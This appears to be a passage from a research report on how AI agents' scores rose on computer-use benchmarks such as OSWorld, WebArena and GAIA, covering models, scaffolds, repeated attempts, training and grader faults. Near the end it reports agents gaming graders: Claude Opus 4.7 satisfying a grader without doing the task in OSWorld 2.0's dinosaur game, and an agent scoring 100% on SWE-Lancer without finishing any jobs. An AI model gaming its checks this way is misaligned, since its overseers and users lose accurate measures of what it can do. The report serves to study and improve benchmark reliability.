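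Growth rates can also differ by type of test. *Think Fast* (2026) measures horizons for models that must answer without writing out their reasoning, and finds a doubling time of 373 days, about twice METR's 182 days for agents with tools. Its tasks also cover more subjects than METR's. The estimates for individual subjects are noisy but suggest that growth rates differ between them.

### The AI Index's human comparison

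The AI Index uses a simpler measure, dividing the year's best score by the human baseline, so 105% means that AI scores 5% higher than people. On this scale, the launch score on OSWorld is already 17% of human level, whereas the share of the gap closed starts at zero. The two measures get closer as a score approaches the baseline. The 66.3% that the report gives for Claude Opus 4.5 on OSWorld is 92% of human level and closes 90% of the gap.

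Stanford HAI lists OSWorld among the benchmarks where the gap closed fastest and says WebArena has the smallest gap left, at about four points. WebArena scores rose the slowest of the three, but they can still be the closest to human scores because they started rising first. The report's OSWorld score also does not include Agent S3's 72.6% from December 2025.

Its figures for GAIA suggest a rise from about 20% in January 2025 to 74.5% in September, or 6.8 points and 0.31 log-odds a month, twice OSWorld's rate. This largely reflects the addition of better models to Princeton's leaderboard, since 20% was not the best score in January 2025. Trase had reached 35.6% on the private questions four months earlier, and Deep Research scored 67.4% on the public ones a month later. The report also dates GAIA to May 2024, six months after the paper first appeared. Counting from May 2024 would cut GAIA's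 maximum time to the human baseline from 29 months to 23.

### Other benchmarks

Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, had the steepest rise among the AI Index's agent benchmarks, from 15% in 2024 to 93% in early 2026. The report doesn't give the months, but whichever months are used, the rate is at least 0.17 log-odds a month, faster than OSWorld's. MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, rose from about 17% to 64.4%, or between 0.08 and 0.17 log-odds a month. Neither benchmark has a human success rate like the students'. Cybench records how quickly the first human team solved each challenge, and MLE-bench compares agents with the medal thresholds of the original competitions.

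Agents are still well below the human success rate on VisualWebArena. People completed 88.7% of its 910 web tasks, and the best agent had reached 58.3% by May 2026, according to Wizwand's *Web Navigation and Task Automation on VisualWebArena 910 tasks (Full)*. The benchmark, released in January 2024, was then about 28 months old, eight months older than OSWorld was when agents passed the students' score on it. The low agent score may again be partly because few leading developers report results on VisualWebArena.

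*WebGames* (2025) describes its human test in unusual detail. Twenty people in the UK with good web skills, recruited online and paid £18 each, completed 95.7% of its browser challenges in about 80 minutes, and several completed all of them. The best agent completed 43.1%, three times the share that the best systems managed when GAIA and WebArena launched. If the best agent score rose to 95.7% in a year, it would improve by 0.28 log-odds a month, almost twice OSWorld's rate.

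Measured in months, AI closed the gap to human scores somewhat faster on tests of knowledge than on agent benchmarks. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level in one to two years. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it took about a year. But the best model started 26 points behind the experts on GPQA (39% against 65%), compared with 60 to 77 points behind humans on the three agent benchmarks. The review still lists GAIA as an area where people have the advantage, based on scores from 2023.

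The fastest recent rise is on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, recorded a best score of 0.5% at its release in March 2026 and 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard scaffold in September. The score rose by about 10 percentage points a month, or almost 1.0 log-odds a month, more than six times OSWorld's rate.

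The starting score is so close to zero that a small correction changes its log-odds a lot. ARC Prize originally gave the best launch score as 0.37%, and correcting it to 0.50% changes the log-odds by as much as two months of progress on OSWorld. The speed is still real, because the score rose just as fast when it was well away from zero, from 30.2% in late July to 62.7% in early September, or about 1.0 log-odds a month. It is less clear how close agents are to people, because on the day Astra scored 62.7%, it also scored 99.9% with a scaffold that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory.

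## What raised the scores: models, scaffolds and computing budgets

Scores on OSWorld rose because developers trained better models, wrote better scaffolds, let agents take more steps and sometimes ran several attempts at each task. A record score usually combines several of these changes, so the contribution of each can't be determined from the score alone. Some of the verified runs on OSWorld's repaired tasks differ mainly in one respect, which makes the separate effects easier to estimate. In those runs, newer models raised scores by as much as 36.5 points, scaffolds by as much as 33, a larger step budget by as much as 20 and repeated attempts by about 7. These gains can't be added together, because a better model also makes better use of extra steps.

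### Newer models under the same limits

Anthropic's Sonnet models allow the closest comparison between generations. In Yutori's copy of the leaderboard, each worked from screenshots, ran no code and had one attempt per task. The table also includes o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025, and OpenCUA-72B, an open model from the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI.

| Model or system | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
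|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.1% | 35.8% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9% | 58.1% | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | | | 72.1% |
| Computer-Using Agent (OpenAI) | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 39.0% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| o3 | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 (Simular's scaffold) | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% |
| CoAct-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% |

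With 100 steps, the score rose by 27.3 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5 and by another 9.2 to Sonnet 4.6. Most of the scores come from a single run, but repeated runs on the same leaderboard usually differ by a point or two, so the gains are too large to be due to chance.

The score gains don't have a single cause. A new model may have more general knowledge, better reasoning and vision, and more training in using computers, and Anthropic doesn't publish versions that differ in only one of these.

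### Where extra steps stop helping

Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 15.2 points when its limit rose from 15 to 50 steps, but only 4.8 points from the next 50. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, OpenCUA-72B and the two older Sonnet models gained nothing after 50 steps. Sonnet 4 scored 2.5 points lower with 100 steps than with 50. That difference is about nine tasks in a single pair of runs, so it may be chance.

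Extra steps help only if the agent is still making progress when it reaches the limit. An agent that keeps missing the same button will presumably make no progress with 50 more steps. This would explain why Sonnet 4.5 gained more from a larger budget than its predecessors did.

The contributions of models and steps are hard to separate. At 15 steps, replacing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Sonnet 4.5 adds 15.8 points. Giving the older model 100 steps instead of 15 adds 8.5 points. Making both changes adds 35.8 points, which is 11.5 more than the two separate gains combined.

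The 12.24% score from OSWorld's launch came from runs of at most 15 steps, while most recent records came from runs of up to 100. More steps would probably not have helped the launch models much. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general open model from Alibaba that also scored poorly, got 4.4% with 15 steps and only 5.0% with 100.

Steps also vary in how much work they allow. A click counts as one step, but in some scaffolds a single step can start a coding agent that writes and runs up to 20 pieces of code. A system that can write code can therefore do more work within a limit of 100 steps. Memory is also part of the budget. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) varies the number of earlier screenshots the model can see from zero to eight, separately from the number of steps, because every extra image adds to the computation needed for each decision.

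### Planning, clicking and running code

With a limit of 100 steps, o3 completed 23.0% of the tasks on its own and 56.0% inside the Agent S2.5 scaffold. The model could reason well about a task but had no special training in operating a screen, and the scaffold made up for that weakness.

Agent S2.5 divides the work between models. The planning model uses the screenshot to choose the next action, such as "click the Save button in the dialog". A second model uses this description to find the button's coordinates in the screenshot, a task called grounding. The scaffold then clicks there.

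Most of the 33-point "scaffold effect" seems to come from dividing the work with a second model. o3 scored 51.0% when paired with Jedi-7B, a small model trained for grounding, which was 28 points more than on its own. Agent S2.5 scored five points more than this simpler pairing. It has separate grounding models for images, text and structured content such as tables, and it revises the plan after each part of the task.

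Agents that write code can avoid much of the clicking. *CoAct-1* (Song, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding every image in a set of nested folders, resizing them all and compressing the result. One short script can replace a long series of clicks, any of which can go wrong.

CoAct-1 has three main parts. An orchestrator, which runs on o3, breaks the task into pieces and assigns each one either to a programmer (o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model) or to a screen operator (OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent). The programmer writes Python or shell scripts, reads the output and corrects its mistakes. The operator clicks and types. When either finishes a piece, the orchestrator receives a short summary and a new screenshot, and that agent's memory is cleared before its next piece.

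Song and colleagues tested the system with parts removed:

| Version | Success rate | Average steps per completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Screen operator's model alone, 100 steps | 31.4% | 6.1 |
| CoAct-1 with code only | 35.7% | 1.1 |
| CoAct-1 with clicking only | 50.7% | 11.2 |
| Full CoAct-1, 150 steps | 60.8% | 10.2 |

The orchestrator appears to have added about 19 points and code another 10. Code helped most with office software, where it raised the success rate from 43.5% to 64.8%. On operating system tasks, the clicking-only version did slightly better, but only by one task out of 24.

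The quality of the planning matters more than the number of parts. The full system's score fell from 60.8% to 43.4% when o4-mini replaced o3 as the orchestrator. Upgrading the programmer's model from o4-mini to o3 did not raise the score.

Simular later improved its scaffold by removing the separate planner. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2025) began with Agent S2, in which one model set subgoals and another carried them out. With GPT-5, Agent S2 scored 48.8%. Letting a single model plan and act raised the score to 57.9%, and adding a coding agent raised it to 62.6%. The average time per task fell from 39 minutes to 15. The team thinks a single model worked better because newer models can keep track of a short plan themselves, while a separate planner's subgoals can go out of date.

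Scaffolds have added less to stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 72.1% alone and 81.5% in Pointer Agent, a scaffold that can also run code. This is partly because stronger models have less room to improve, but the gain is also smaller in log-odds, which adjust for that (0.53, compared with 1.45 for o3 in Agent S2.5).

Scores still depend on the scaffold. With one attempt per task, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 66.0% in Agent S3, 67.1% in a scaffold from the automation company UiPath, 74.5% in HIPPO Agent and 76.3% in VLAA-GUI, from a university group. Stanford HAI lists 66.3% for the model. If that is its score without an elaborate scaffold, Agent S3 and UiPath's scaffold made almost no difference, while HIPPO Agent added about 8 points and VLAA-GUI added 10.

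### Ten attempts at each task

Agent S3 set its December 2025 record of 72.6% by attempting every task ten times and submitting one of the results. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues call the selection method Behavior Judge. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task on ten copies of the virtual machine, all with the same starting state. For the record, GPT-5 made five of the attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 the other five.
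2. For each action, a model compares the screenshots from before and after it and notes what changed. The software marks where the mouse clicked and enlarges that part of the screen, which makes it easier to notice that a click on "Save" did nothing.
3. The notes from each attempt form a short account of what happened, together with the first and last screenshots.
4. A judge model reads all ten accounts side by side and chooses the attempt that best completes the task.
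5. OSWorld's grader checks only the chosen attempt.

This raised GPT-5's score from 62.6% to 69.9% and the smaller GPT-5 Mini's from 49.8% to 60.2%. Opus 4.5 scored 69.9% with four attempts of its own, 3.9 points above its single-attempt average of 66.0%. A higher score of 72.6% isn't a fair measure of how much the method improved Opus 4.5, because half of the attempts behind it came from GPT-5.

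Mixing models helps because they fail on different tasks. At least one of four attempts by Opus 4.5 succeeded on 74.5% of the tasks, compared with 79.1% when Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 made two attempts each. The mixed system scored 71.6% because its judge had to pick an attempt without knowing which ones the grader would pass.

Running more attempts helps little without a good way to choose between them. When a judge rated each of GPT-5 Mini's ten attempts separately on a scale from 1 to 5, the score was 50.4%, barely above that of the average attempt. Comparing accounts of the attempts directly gave 60.2%.

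The method is expensive. One attempt with GPT-5 cost $0.72 per task on average, so ten cost more than $7 before any summaries or judging. When the total number of steps was small, a single agent did best, because dividing them among many attempts left each with too few to finish. But ten attempts sharing 1,000 steps beat a single agent by 6.4 points.

Agent S3's 66.0% with one attempt is the fairer figure for comparing skill under equal conditions, because the students appear to have had one attempt at each task. That figure is below the students' score. If a second person had also tried every task and a perfect judge had chosen the better result, the students' success rate might have been as high as 92%.

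A customer who receives one finished file might reasonably judge the whole system by how often that file is correct, even if the system made ten attempts out of sight. Making repeated attempts works only if the computer can be copied. Ten attempts at sending an email could send ten emails, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that attempts can interfere with one another when they share an email account, online storage or a shopping cart.

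Repeated attempts affect the date when agents first passed the students, but they don't explain the later rise. According to Yutori, none of the verified systems that have since scored above 72.6% used repeated attempts.

### Training models to use a computer

Developers train models to use computers in two main ways. In the first, people carry out tasks while software records each screenshot and action, and the model learns to predict the person's next action. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks on virtual machines, a program checks each result, and training makes the actions from successful attempts more likely.

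In July 2025, XLANG Lab concluded that leading models succeeded mainly because of large collections of human demonstrations. The lab also noted that o3 scored 23.0%, far above the 5% scored by OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, and suggested that general training and reasoning help even without a focus on computer use. Both conclusions are informed judgements, because the companies keep their training data private.

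Open models provide some evidence that training on human demonstrations raises scores. OpenCUA's developers built a tool to record people at work, collected tasks from several operating systems and added written reasoning to the recordings. OpenCUA-72B scored 45.0% at 100 steps, compared with 5.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general model of the same size. With 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), the specialised model scored 34.8% and the general one 3.9%. The models may differ in other ways, but gaps of 30 to 40 points are hard to explain without the specialised training.

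More recent projects combine the two methods. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) trains a model on examples, lets it practise on automatically checked tasks, looks for the kinds of task it still fails, and updates both the examples and the practice tasks before training the next version. Scores rose from one version to the next, but because the examples and the practice tasks changed together, the rise doesn't show how much each contributed.

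UI-TARS-2 from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also relies on reinforcement learning over many steps. It scored 53.1% in October 2025, almost twice the 27.4% of the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS-1.5. The whole difference can't be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the newer model may also be larger or trained on better examples. The effect of practice is easier to isolate on WebArena, where Qwen3-VL-32B gained 10.7 points after practising on the benchmark's own tasks.

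Specialised training can make up for a model's small size. Holo3, from the French company H Company, has 35 billion parameters, with only about 3 billion active at a time, judging by its name. It scored 80.4% in April 2026, well above Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, the best verified general models at that point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 passed it in July with 80.7%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 86.0% in August.

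### What the Holistic Agent Leaderboard adds

Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* allows similar comparisons on GAIA. Its software can run any agent on nine benchmarks covering web use, programming, science and customer service. It runs tasks on hundreds of virtual machines at once, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours, and records every model call and its cost. The paper reports 21,730 runs of individual tasks with nine models, at a total cost of about $40,000. The nine benchmarks do not include OSWorld or WebArena.

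To test the effect of reasoning effort, the team made 36 comparisons in which the model, scaffold and benchmark stayed the same and only the effort changed. In 21 of them, more reasoning gave equal or lower accuracy. (The paper's abstract describes this as "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which overlooks the ties.)

More reasoning effort can raise or lower a score, depending on the scaffold. On the *GAIA Benchmark* page, o4-mini falls from 58.2% at low effort to 54.5% at high effort in the Generalist scaffold, but rises from 47.9% to 55.8% in Open Deep Research. Each score comes from one run on 165 questions and has a sampling error of about four points, so the fall may be chance.

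"High" effort also allowed fairly little reasoning. For Anthropic's models, the limit was 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words, so the finding is weak evidence about models that can reason for much longer.

Scaffolds made a much larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with high effort scored 64.2% in the Generalist scaffold and 35.8% in the other. That 28-point gap is close to the 33 points o3 gained from Agent S2.5 on OSWorld. For o4-mini with high effort, the gap between the two scaffolds was only about one point.

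*Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) reports errors in how the project counted costs and graded some runs. The software logged some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the recorded usage in 70 of 134 sets of runs and left 46 unaffected. The Princeton team confirmed the error and in October 2026 added a warning to each benchmark's page. As of early November, it had not recalculated the costs, so the amounts listed for GAIA, such as $666 for Claude Opus 4, could be up to twice what the team spent. Because only some runs are affected, the error can also change which agents look like good value.

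A grading error affected the comparison of scaffolds on an airline customer-service benchmark. The Generalist scaffold appeared to score 13 points lower than one written for that benchmark. Liu found that the grader had checked only about half of the Generalist's runs. The others ended in a way that never started the check, so the software recorded them as failures. Once Liu graded them, the gap disappeared. GAIA's scores should not have this problem, since its grader only compares a final answer with a reference answer.

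Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the project's data to ask whether models or scaffolds explain more of the differences in scores. They measure how reliably a benchmark ranks models on a scale from 0 to 1:

reliability = M ÷ (M + T/t + S/s + R/(t × s))

M is the variation between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. T measures how much the models' relative strengths change from task to task, S measures how much they change from scaffold to scaffold, and R is the remaining variation. There are t tasks and s scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain t but leaves S/s unchanged, so even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks.

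The reliability of rankings was 0.94 to 0.99 for complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for models. Across all nine benchmarks, the evidence did not favour either models or scaffolds as the larger source of differences in overall scores. Scaffolds probably had more influence than models on which tasks an agent completed (84% probability).

This near tie applies to the models on the leaderboard, most of which came out within about a year of one another. Better models probably explain a larger share of the rise since 2023, because GPT-4 differs much more from a 2026 model than the leaderboard models do from one another.

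### Which causes mattered more on OSWorld

Better clicking probably raised scores on OSWorld more than on WebArena or GAIA. OSWorld agents mostly work from screenshots, and inaccurate clicks were common in their 2024 failures. WebArena agents can read pages as text, while GAIA agents have to submit an answer, using whatever tools the developer chooses. On OSWorld, o3 gained 28 points when paired with a grounding model, which is strong evidence that clicking had held it back there, but nobody appears to have tested the same pairing on the other two benchmarks.

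Code is a weaker explanation for the higher scores. It added 10 points to CoAct-1's score on OSWorld, largely because many of the benchmark's tasks end in a file that a script can edit directly. Agents have fewer chances to do this on WebArena, where tasks take place on websites. On GAIA, code could help with calculations and attached files from the beginning, so it was less of a new advantage.

A larger step budget raised scores on OSWorld, where Sonnet 4.5 gained 20 points when its budget rose from 15 to 100 steps. It is unclear whether the effect was larger than on WebArena, because there are no comparable scores at different step budgets for WebArena's leading agents. GAIA's leaderboard accepts a file of answers and doesn't limit the number of steps.

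Repeated attempts raised scores by similar amounts across benchmarks. They added 7.3 points to GPT-5's score on OSWorld and about 5 to Deep Research's on GAIA. On WebArena, NEC's agent gained about 4 points by choosing between several possible actions at each step and running parallel sub-agents. Other causes were more specific to one benchmark. Developers of WebArena agents benefited from knowing its few websites, and the record-setting systems on GAIA combined several models with specialised search tools.

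Results for general models fit the explanation that developers mainly improved their models' ability to operate a screen. On WebArena, Kimi K2.5 beat OpenAI's Operator's score from a year earlier by less than a point. On OSWorld, it scored 63.3%, 25 points above the 38.1% that OpenAI announced in January 2025 for the model behind Operator (the model's 32.6% comes from runs limited to 50 steps). The comparison isn't conclusive, because Operator's prompt for WebArena included advice about the websites and Kimi K2.5's may not have. Settling the question would require adding the same improvements to one agent, one at a time, and running each version on all three benchmarks.

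## How faulty tasks, repairs and leaked answers change the scores

A benchmark score can change even when the agents don't. OSWorld's maintainers have repaired its tasks and graders, websites that some tasks depend on have changed, and some developers have trained agents on the tasks used to test them. Repairs probably account for less than a fifth of the rise in OSWorld scores up to December 2025, and changes in grading for less than a tenth of the rise on GAIA and WebArena. The effect of leaked answers is harder to measure, but scores have also risen steeply on questions whose answers are secret.

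### How a fault moves the success rate

A false fail is a correct run that the grader rejects. One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably change the spacing of the empty line between them or leave it alone, but according to XLANG Lab, the original grader did not accept both. Each such error lowers a capable agent's score by 0.27 points.

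A false pass is an incorrect run that the grader accepts. In one task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to zoom out a little. Epoch AI found that the grader checks only whether the zoom has gone down, so an agent that shrank the sheet to an unreadable 10% would pass.

Ambiguous instructions can move a score in either direction, because the agent has to guess what the task's writer meant. In one OSWorld task, the user wants Bluetooth switched off on a machine where it is unavailable. The agent could treat this as already done or declare the task infeasible. An agent that had practised on the benchmark could have learned which answer earns the point.

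A changed website can make a task impossible for every agent tested afterwards. One task relied on a data export that speedtest.net later removed. If such changes broke ten tasks that an agent used to pass, and the maintainers later fixed them, the agent's score would fall by 2.7 points and then recover.

The combined effect of false fails and false passes depends on how good the agent is:

score = p × (1 − f) + (1 − p) × g

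Here p is the share of tasks the agent truly completes, f is the share of correct runs that the grader rejects, and g is the share of incorrect runs that it accepts. Suppose f is 10% and g is 5%. An agent that truly completes 12% of the tasks would score 15.2%, and one that completes 90% would score 81.5%. The true gain is 78 points, but the measured gain is 66. Faults that stay the same therefore tend to make progress look smaller than it is. Scores rise without agents truly completing more tasks when someone changes the grader between two measurements so that it rejects fewer correct runs, or when agents learn to exploit a lax grader.

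### The July 2025 repair of OSWorld

XLANG Lab spent more than 400 working hours checking OSWorld before its release in April 2024. Over the next 15 months, the lab still collected about 300 reports of problems. Around ten people spent about two months fixing them.

The team mostly changed the graders and left the instructions alone, so that new scores would stay comparable with old ones. The repaired graders ignore dollar signs in currency cells and allow some variation in colour. For some web tasks, they check the address of the page the agent reached instead of the page's layout, which changes more often. One ticket site blocked automated visitors, so the team replaced it with a similar site.

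Some tasks had failed before the agent did anything. In one, the user wanted a screenshot pasted at the cursor, and a setup script moved the cursor to the ninth line by pressing the down key eight times. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up in the wrong place.

Epoch AI, however, says the update changed most of the instructions as well as the graders. The two accounts may differ because the team made many small clarifications, such as adding an exact file name or format.

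Many of the reports came from companies whose agents OSWorld ranks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and ByteDance. A developer has more reason to report a grader that rejects its agent's correct work than one that accepts the agent's mistakes, so the repair may have removed more false fails than false passes.

Even so, OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent scored 1.3 points lower on the repaired tasks than on the old ones. That difference is within the usual variation between runs, and XLANG Lab built its scaffold for the model partly from other projects' code, so the repair could still have raised or lowered the score by a few points.

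*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that, before the repair, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. It estimated that this lowered the section score of ByteDance's UI-TARS by 28 points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the estimate holds only if the agent would have completed all of them had they worked. On the full benchmark, the loss would be at most 3.5 points.

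### Faults that remained after the repair

Epoch AI reviewed the repaired benchmark when the best score was almost 70%. One reviewer categorised every task, and a second checked a random sample. Their percentages are out of the 361 tasks that don't need Google Drive, and a task can fall into more than one category.

| Finding | Share of tasks | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors that make the task invalid | 10% | 36 |
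| Depends on live data from the internet | 10% | 36 |
| Instruction changed again after the July repair | 10% | 36 |
| Can be completed with typed commands alone | 15% | 54 |
| Scripts can replace much of the clicking | a further 30% | 108 |

The serious errors include a wrong answer key for a task that involves filling the gaps in a price table with the average and then finding the median. The reviewers got 25.27, but the key gives 24.93. Another task refers to an "IMDB Top 30 list" that the reviewers could not identify. In a third, a user complains that Chrome always opens an unwanted website and asks what to do. An agent could answer the question by explaining the solution, but the grader only checks whether the computer has been changed.

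Epoch AI considers the continual changes to instructions highly unusual for a fixed benchmark. If the old wording made a task needlessly hard, correcting it raises scores even if the agents haven't improved. OSWorld-Verified scores from different months may therefore come from slightly different tests.

The last two rows of the table affect what a score means, though they do not describe faults. About 45% of the tasks need little clicking. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it, which a short script can do. The reviewers saw Claude Sonnet 4 install software for editing spreadsheets with code, even though its scaffold included no tool for running code.

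Scripts can't explain the highest scores, though. An agent that completed all of these tasks would still have to complete half of the others to match the students' 72%, and 82% of the others to reach 90.2%.

### Why 90.2% is possible with 10% of tasks flawed

Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of the tasks are flawed. If nobody could pass those tasks, the highest possible score would be about 90%. Intelligence-Indeed Agent scored 90.2% in July 2026. The 0.2-point difference isn't meaningful, since the 10% is rounded, but under that assumption the agent would have had to complete every sound task, which is hard to believe.

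A more likely explanation is that agents can pass some of the flawed tasks. If d is the flawed share and k is the proportion of flawed tasks that an agent can still pass, the highest attainable score is

100% − d × (1 − k)

With d at 10% and k at one half, the limit is 95%.

k is probably well above zero, for several reasons. Epoch AI's 10% includes tasks that are too easy to pass because their graders are lax. Some ambiguous tasks have an intended answer that an agent can guess or learn. XLANG Lab has also kept correcting tasks, so the flawed share may have been lower by July 2026 than when Epoch AI measured it.

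Intelligence-Indeed Agent failed about 36 tasks, the same number that Epoch AI considered seriously flawed. The overall score doesn't show whether these are mostly the same tasks. If they are, OSWorld has almost nothing left to measure, but if not, the agent still makes real mistakes on sound tasks.

### Correct runs among the failures

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reviews 150 runs marked as failures on five benchmarks and judges 23 of those verdicts wrong (15.3%). For OSWorld, the figure is 10 of 57 (17.5%). The OSWorld runs come from OSWorld-Verified, so these errors remained after the July repair.

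About one in six of the failure verdicts was wrong (ten of 57), but the agent had done the task in only eight of those ten runs (14% of the 57), and the grader missed it. The other two runs were on broken tasks, which the agent had not completed. In one, the agent had to report the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. With only 57 runs, the true share of wrong verdicts could plausibly be from 10 to 29%.

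At the 14% rate, an agent that scores 72.6% would lose 3.8 points to false fails. False fails should make up a larger share of the strongest agents' failures, because those agents make fewer real mistakes while the graders' faults remain. The audit included no runs marked as successes, so it gives no estimate of how many passes were undeserved.

The audit's verdicts are also uncertain. Two AI models labelled all 150 runs, and two groups of people independently reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, one model labelled 7.7% of the original verdicts as wrong, while one human group labelled 20.2% as wrong. The models also flagged far fewer false fails when they were not given the screenshots.

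### WebArena's graders err in both directions

The business-software company ServiceNow hosts WebArena-Verified, the repaired version of WebArena. Its developers audited all 812 tasks along with their reference answers and graders. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* gives an example of a false pass they removed. On a data-retrieval task, an agent could pass by opening the correct page without retrieving the data, because the old grader checked only the page. Agents now have to state what kind of task they performed and whether they succeeded.

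The new version also specifies the format of answers. One task originally asked for the "full address" of every US international airport within 60 km of Niagara Falls, which agents interpreted in different ways. The repaired task asks for the name, state and postcode. ServiceNow's example of the problem is one agent's long address for Buffalo's airport, but that answer would have failed in any format, because the agent said there was only one airport and the repaired answer key lists two.

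*WebArena Verified* reports reducing false fails by about 11% for the one agent tested. The abstract could mean 11% of the false fails or 11 percentage points of the success rate, and the difference is large. If false fails had lowered an agent's success rate by 8 points, removing 11% of them would raise it by less than one point.

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* compares the grader's verdicts on GPT-5.5's runs with those of human reviewers. In the best of four set-ups, the grader passed the model on 51 of 165 tasks, while the reviewers passed it on 63. Across the four set-ups, human review raised the score by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The grader had wrongly failed between 15.5% and 24.6% of the runs that the reviewers accepted.

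If a much stronger agent lost a fifth of its correct runs in the same way, a true success rate of 90% would appear as 72%, about what OpAgent scored on the full benchmark. The 90% figure is probably too generous, because NEC's agent reached only 75.7% even though people had checked its verdicts by hand.

The original grader also produced false passes, which Zhu and colleagues estimate overstate success by 1.4 to 5.2%. It ignored irrelevant material in some answers, and the AI model that judged answers accepted an empty reply on impossible tasks. Human reviewers checked only GPT-5.5's failures for errors, so its corrected scores still include any false passes.

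Developers also run different versions of the test. *Surfer 2* used a majority vote of five AI judges to grade some answers and gave its agent extra prompts for each type of site. *Web$hell* (2026) left out 23 tasks of the repaired version because the Wikipedia copy they need could not be downloaded. WebArena Verified Hard has 137 tasks according to its abstract and 258 according to ServiceNow's documentation. XLANG Lab also saw some groups change OSWorld tasks to score higher before it began checking scores.

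### A checklist for agent benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues drew on problems like these to write a three-part checklist. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to test. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an agent if and only if it completed the task. The third part covers reporting, including whether developers disclose known faults and give the statistical uncertainty of scores.

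Many of the items are practical steps for developers, such as freezing the environment, clearing away anything left over from the previous task, and keeping agents away from the answers. Another is to write a program that solves every task, which would expose any that are impossible by accident. Of ten well-known benchmarks, including OSWorld, WebArena and GAIA, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting.

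One of the easiest ways to check a benchmark is to test an agent that does nothing. On the airline section of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, such an agent scored 38%, while a working agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. The tasks that the do-nothing agent passed were deliberately impossible, and success meant leaving the records unchanged.

OSWorld has a milder version of this problem. An agent that declared every task infeasible would pass the 30 that really are, scoring 8.1% without doing any useful work. The best system at launch scored 12.24%, only about four points higher, though this doesn't mean it simply gave up.

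### Exposure to answers and grading shortcuts

Contamination occurs when an agent encounters benchmark material in its training data or through a web search, so its score partly reflects prior knowledge of the test. OSWorld is exposed because its tasks and reference files are public. Epoch AI rates the risk as medium and knows of no agent that has looked up the reference files during a test.

Training on a benchmark's own tasks can raise scores even if the model never sees the answers. Qwen3-VL-32B gained 10.7 points on WebArena this way. Such a gain may come partly from a general improvement in using websites and partly from familiarity with these particular tasks. OSAgent's score on OSWorld may also partly reflect familiarity with the benchmark's tasks. Training on close copies of test tasks raises the same problem, because an agent can learn a task's solution from a version with different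 names and numbers.

Direct evidence about leaked answers is limited. Trase scored slightly higher on GAIA's public questions than on its private ones. Leaked answers could explain the difference, but so could easier public questions.

Agents can also satisfy a grader without doing the task, as Claude Opus 4.7 did in OSWorld 2.0's dinosaur game. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, without finishing any of them. This result doesn't show that agents on the SWE-Lancer leaderboard did so. On KernelBench, which tests whether AI can write fast code for graphics chips, lax tests overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

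Newer benchmarks also have grading faults. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit of Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark where leading agents score below 1% on the hardest level. In 27 of the 82 tasks audited, the grader accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. Of 158 separate faults, 91 made the grader too lenient and 29 made it too strict. On DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a reference solution with one piece removed.

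False fails are more prominent in the OSWorld and WebArena audits than in these results, partly because the audit methods differ. People who review failed runs can find only false fails, while auditors who submit deliberately wrong solutions are likely to find lax graders, so a complete audit would need both methods.

Gains on private and newly written tests support the view that agents have really improved. The best score on GAIA's private questions rose from about 26% to more than 92% in two years, and the best scores on OSWorld 2.0 and WebArena-Pro have risen steeply since those benchmarks appeared in 2026.

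Agents could not have memorised answers to tasks that did not exist when their models were trained, but developers can practise on a new benchmark's tasks once these are public. They can also submit to GAIA repeatedly and keep what works. Still, leaks would have to be large and widespread to explain gains on so many separate tests. Leaks better explain an unusually high score from one system than the general rise.

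### How much of the rise comes from the tests

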